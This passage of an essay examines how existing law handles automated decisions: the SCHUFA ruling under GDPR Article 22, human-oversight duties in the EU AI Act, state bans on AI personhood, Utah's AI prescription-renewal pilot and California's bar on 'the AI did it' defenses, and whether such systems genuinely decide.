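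In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by adding a human signature. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who signed, which is also how to tell a decision-maker from an adviser. If the ruling extends to hospitals, Article 22 could cover software whose ranking doctors nearly always follow, even though a doctor approves each order.

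The imagined hospital would struggle to comply with this law. Because its software uses health data, which is subject to stricter rules, the hospital would need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both patients competing for the bed would have to consent, and a patient with a severe blood infection may be unable to. In practice, the legislature would have to authorise the arrangement. The right to contest the decision would also offer little protection, since a patient could die before anyone heard the complaint.

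Other countries give weaker rights. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 law, though it kept the tighter restriction for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions but does not require the reviewer to be human, so another program might do the review. California, by contrast, has since 2025 allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse insurance cover for a treatment as medically unnecessary.

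Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers need to be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, and that category could include the bed software.

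These duties do not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the bed software, a doctor who could stop the order might be enough if she had time to do so. The duties are the best-known legal requirement of human oversight, but they are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

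### No legal personhood for machines

Some American states have ruled out the legal personhood that List would consider giving to AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah, which lets software renew prescriptions, forbids any government body in the state to recognise an AI system, animal, plant or body of water as a legal person.

The agreement with Doctronic does not conflict with the laws against AI personhood, because it gives the company permission to use its system, and patients can still sue the company and its doctors. The laws do rule out one way of holding a machine itself responsible, which is to treat it as a legal person. Legislators excluded AI from personhood, along with rivers, regardless of what it can do. Even if a future system judged every case as well as a good doctor, answered for its decisions and owned money, Utah courts could not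 recognise it as a person. An A-corp, a special company linking AI agents to identifiable people, might still be possible, because companies are already legal persons.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the harm. The law is narrower than List's strict liability, but it rules out the excuse he was worried about.

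### What the rules leave untested

None of these rules tests whether a machine can judge an option to be wrong and act on that judgement. Utah measures agreement with doctors, Britain will measure safe and legal driving, and the Pentagon requires a weapon to work as its designers expect. Britain's requirement of good repute comes closest to a test of character, but it applies to the company. Article 14 likewise concerns the competence of the human overseer.

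Some of the tests overlap with moral competence. A careful and competent driver slows down near a school and gives a nervous cyclist more room than the law requires, so a car that met the standard would have to do much of what a considerate person does. It could do so without understanding why cyclists matter. Negligence law similarly judges people by their conduct, not their motives.

Utah requires the system to pass difficult cases to a doctor, which takes an ability similar to the one the bed software needs when a clerk has lost a request. Suppose a woman has missed a blood test because she could not get time off work, and her blood-pressure pills run out tomorrow. The guideline may count against renewal, but a good doctor would probably give her enough for a month and arrange the test. The system only has to notice that something is irregular and send her to a doctor, who can weigh her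 circumstances. But people drew up most of the warning signs in advance, so the pilot is weak evidence of whether the system would notice a problem that nobody had listed.

The rules mostly depend on reliable performance, a narrow task and a person or company that must answer for harm, rather than on moral agency. But arbitration largely replaces that accountability with consent, and military policy replaces it with discipline inside the armed forces, which may punish a commander but gives the victim no claim.

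### Which of them really decide

The AI arbitrator is not a genuine decision-maker as long as the human arbitrator does her job. Doctronic's system isn't one either in its first stage, because a doctor approves each renewal and another doctor considers the cases the system turns down. It would become one in the second stage, because a doctor would review its decisions only later. She might then ring the patient, but he might already have taken the pills. The pharmacist could still object, but she would only be checking the system's decision.

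A car that passes the British test would make hundreds of genuine decisions on every journey, and one of them might be the choice in List's example between hitting a child and hitting a parked vehicle. An autonomous weapon also makes genuine decisions when it chooses among targets that no person has seen. Its commander makes an important decision by launching it, as the hospital's board does by adopting a rule, but does not decide which particular target to hit.

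Governments have already accepted, or are preparing to accept, genuine decision-makers without requiring even a small degree of moral agency. List could reply that his question is what society ought to do, and that existing practice may be wrong. The existence of a rule is poor evidence that the rule is good, especially when the people it may harm had no part in writing it. Parliament, for example, later rewrote the rule that had let the ferry company escape conviction.

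Existing practice shows that regulators can write workable terms without first settling whether machines are conscious or have free will. On present evidence, a strict requirement of moral agency would keep Doctronic's system in its first stage permanently and keep every self-driving car off British roads. It is not yet clear how great a loss that would be, because Utah has not measured the system's benefits and Britain has not authorised any self-driving cars.

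We can learn much less from the civilian examples about choices like the one between the two patients. Regulators picked prescription renewals because the task is routine, and excluded emergency care and unstable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test a use when the possible mistakes are more serious and harder to reverse. If renewals go well for years, that will be a reason to trust software with more renewals, but it will not show that software can choose who gets the last bed, because officials chose renewals partly to avoid such choices.
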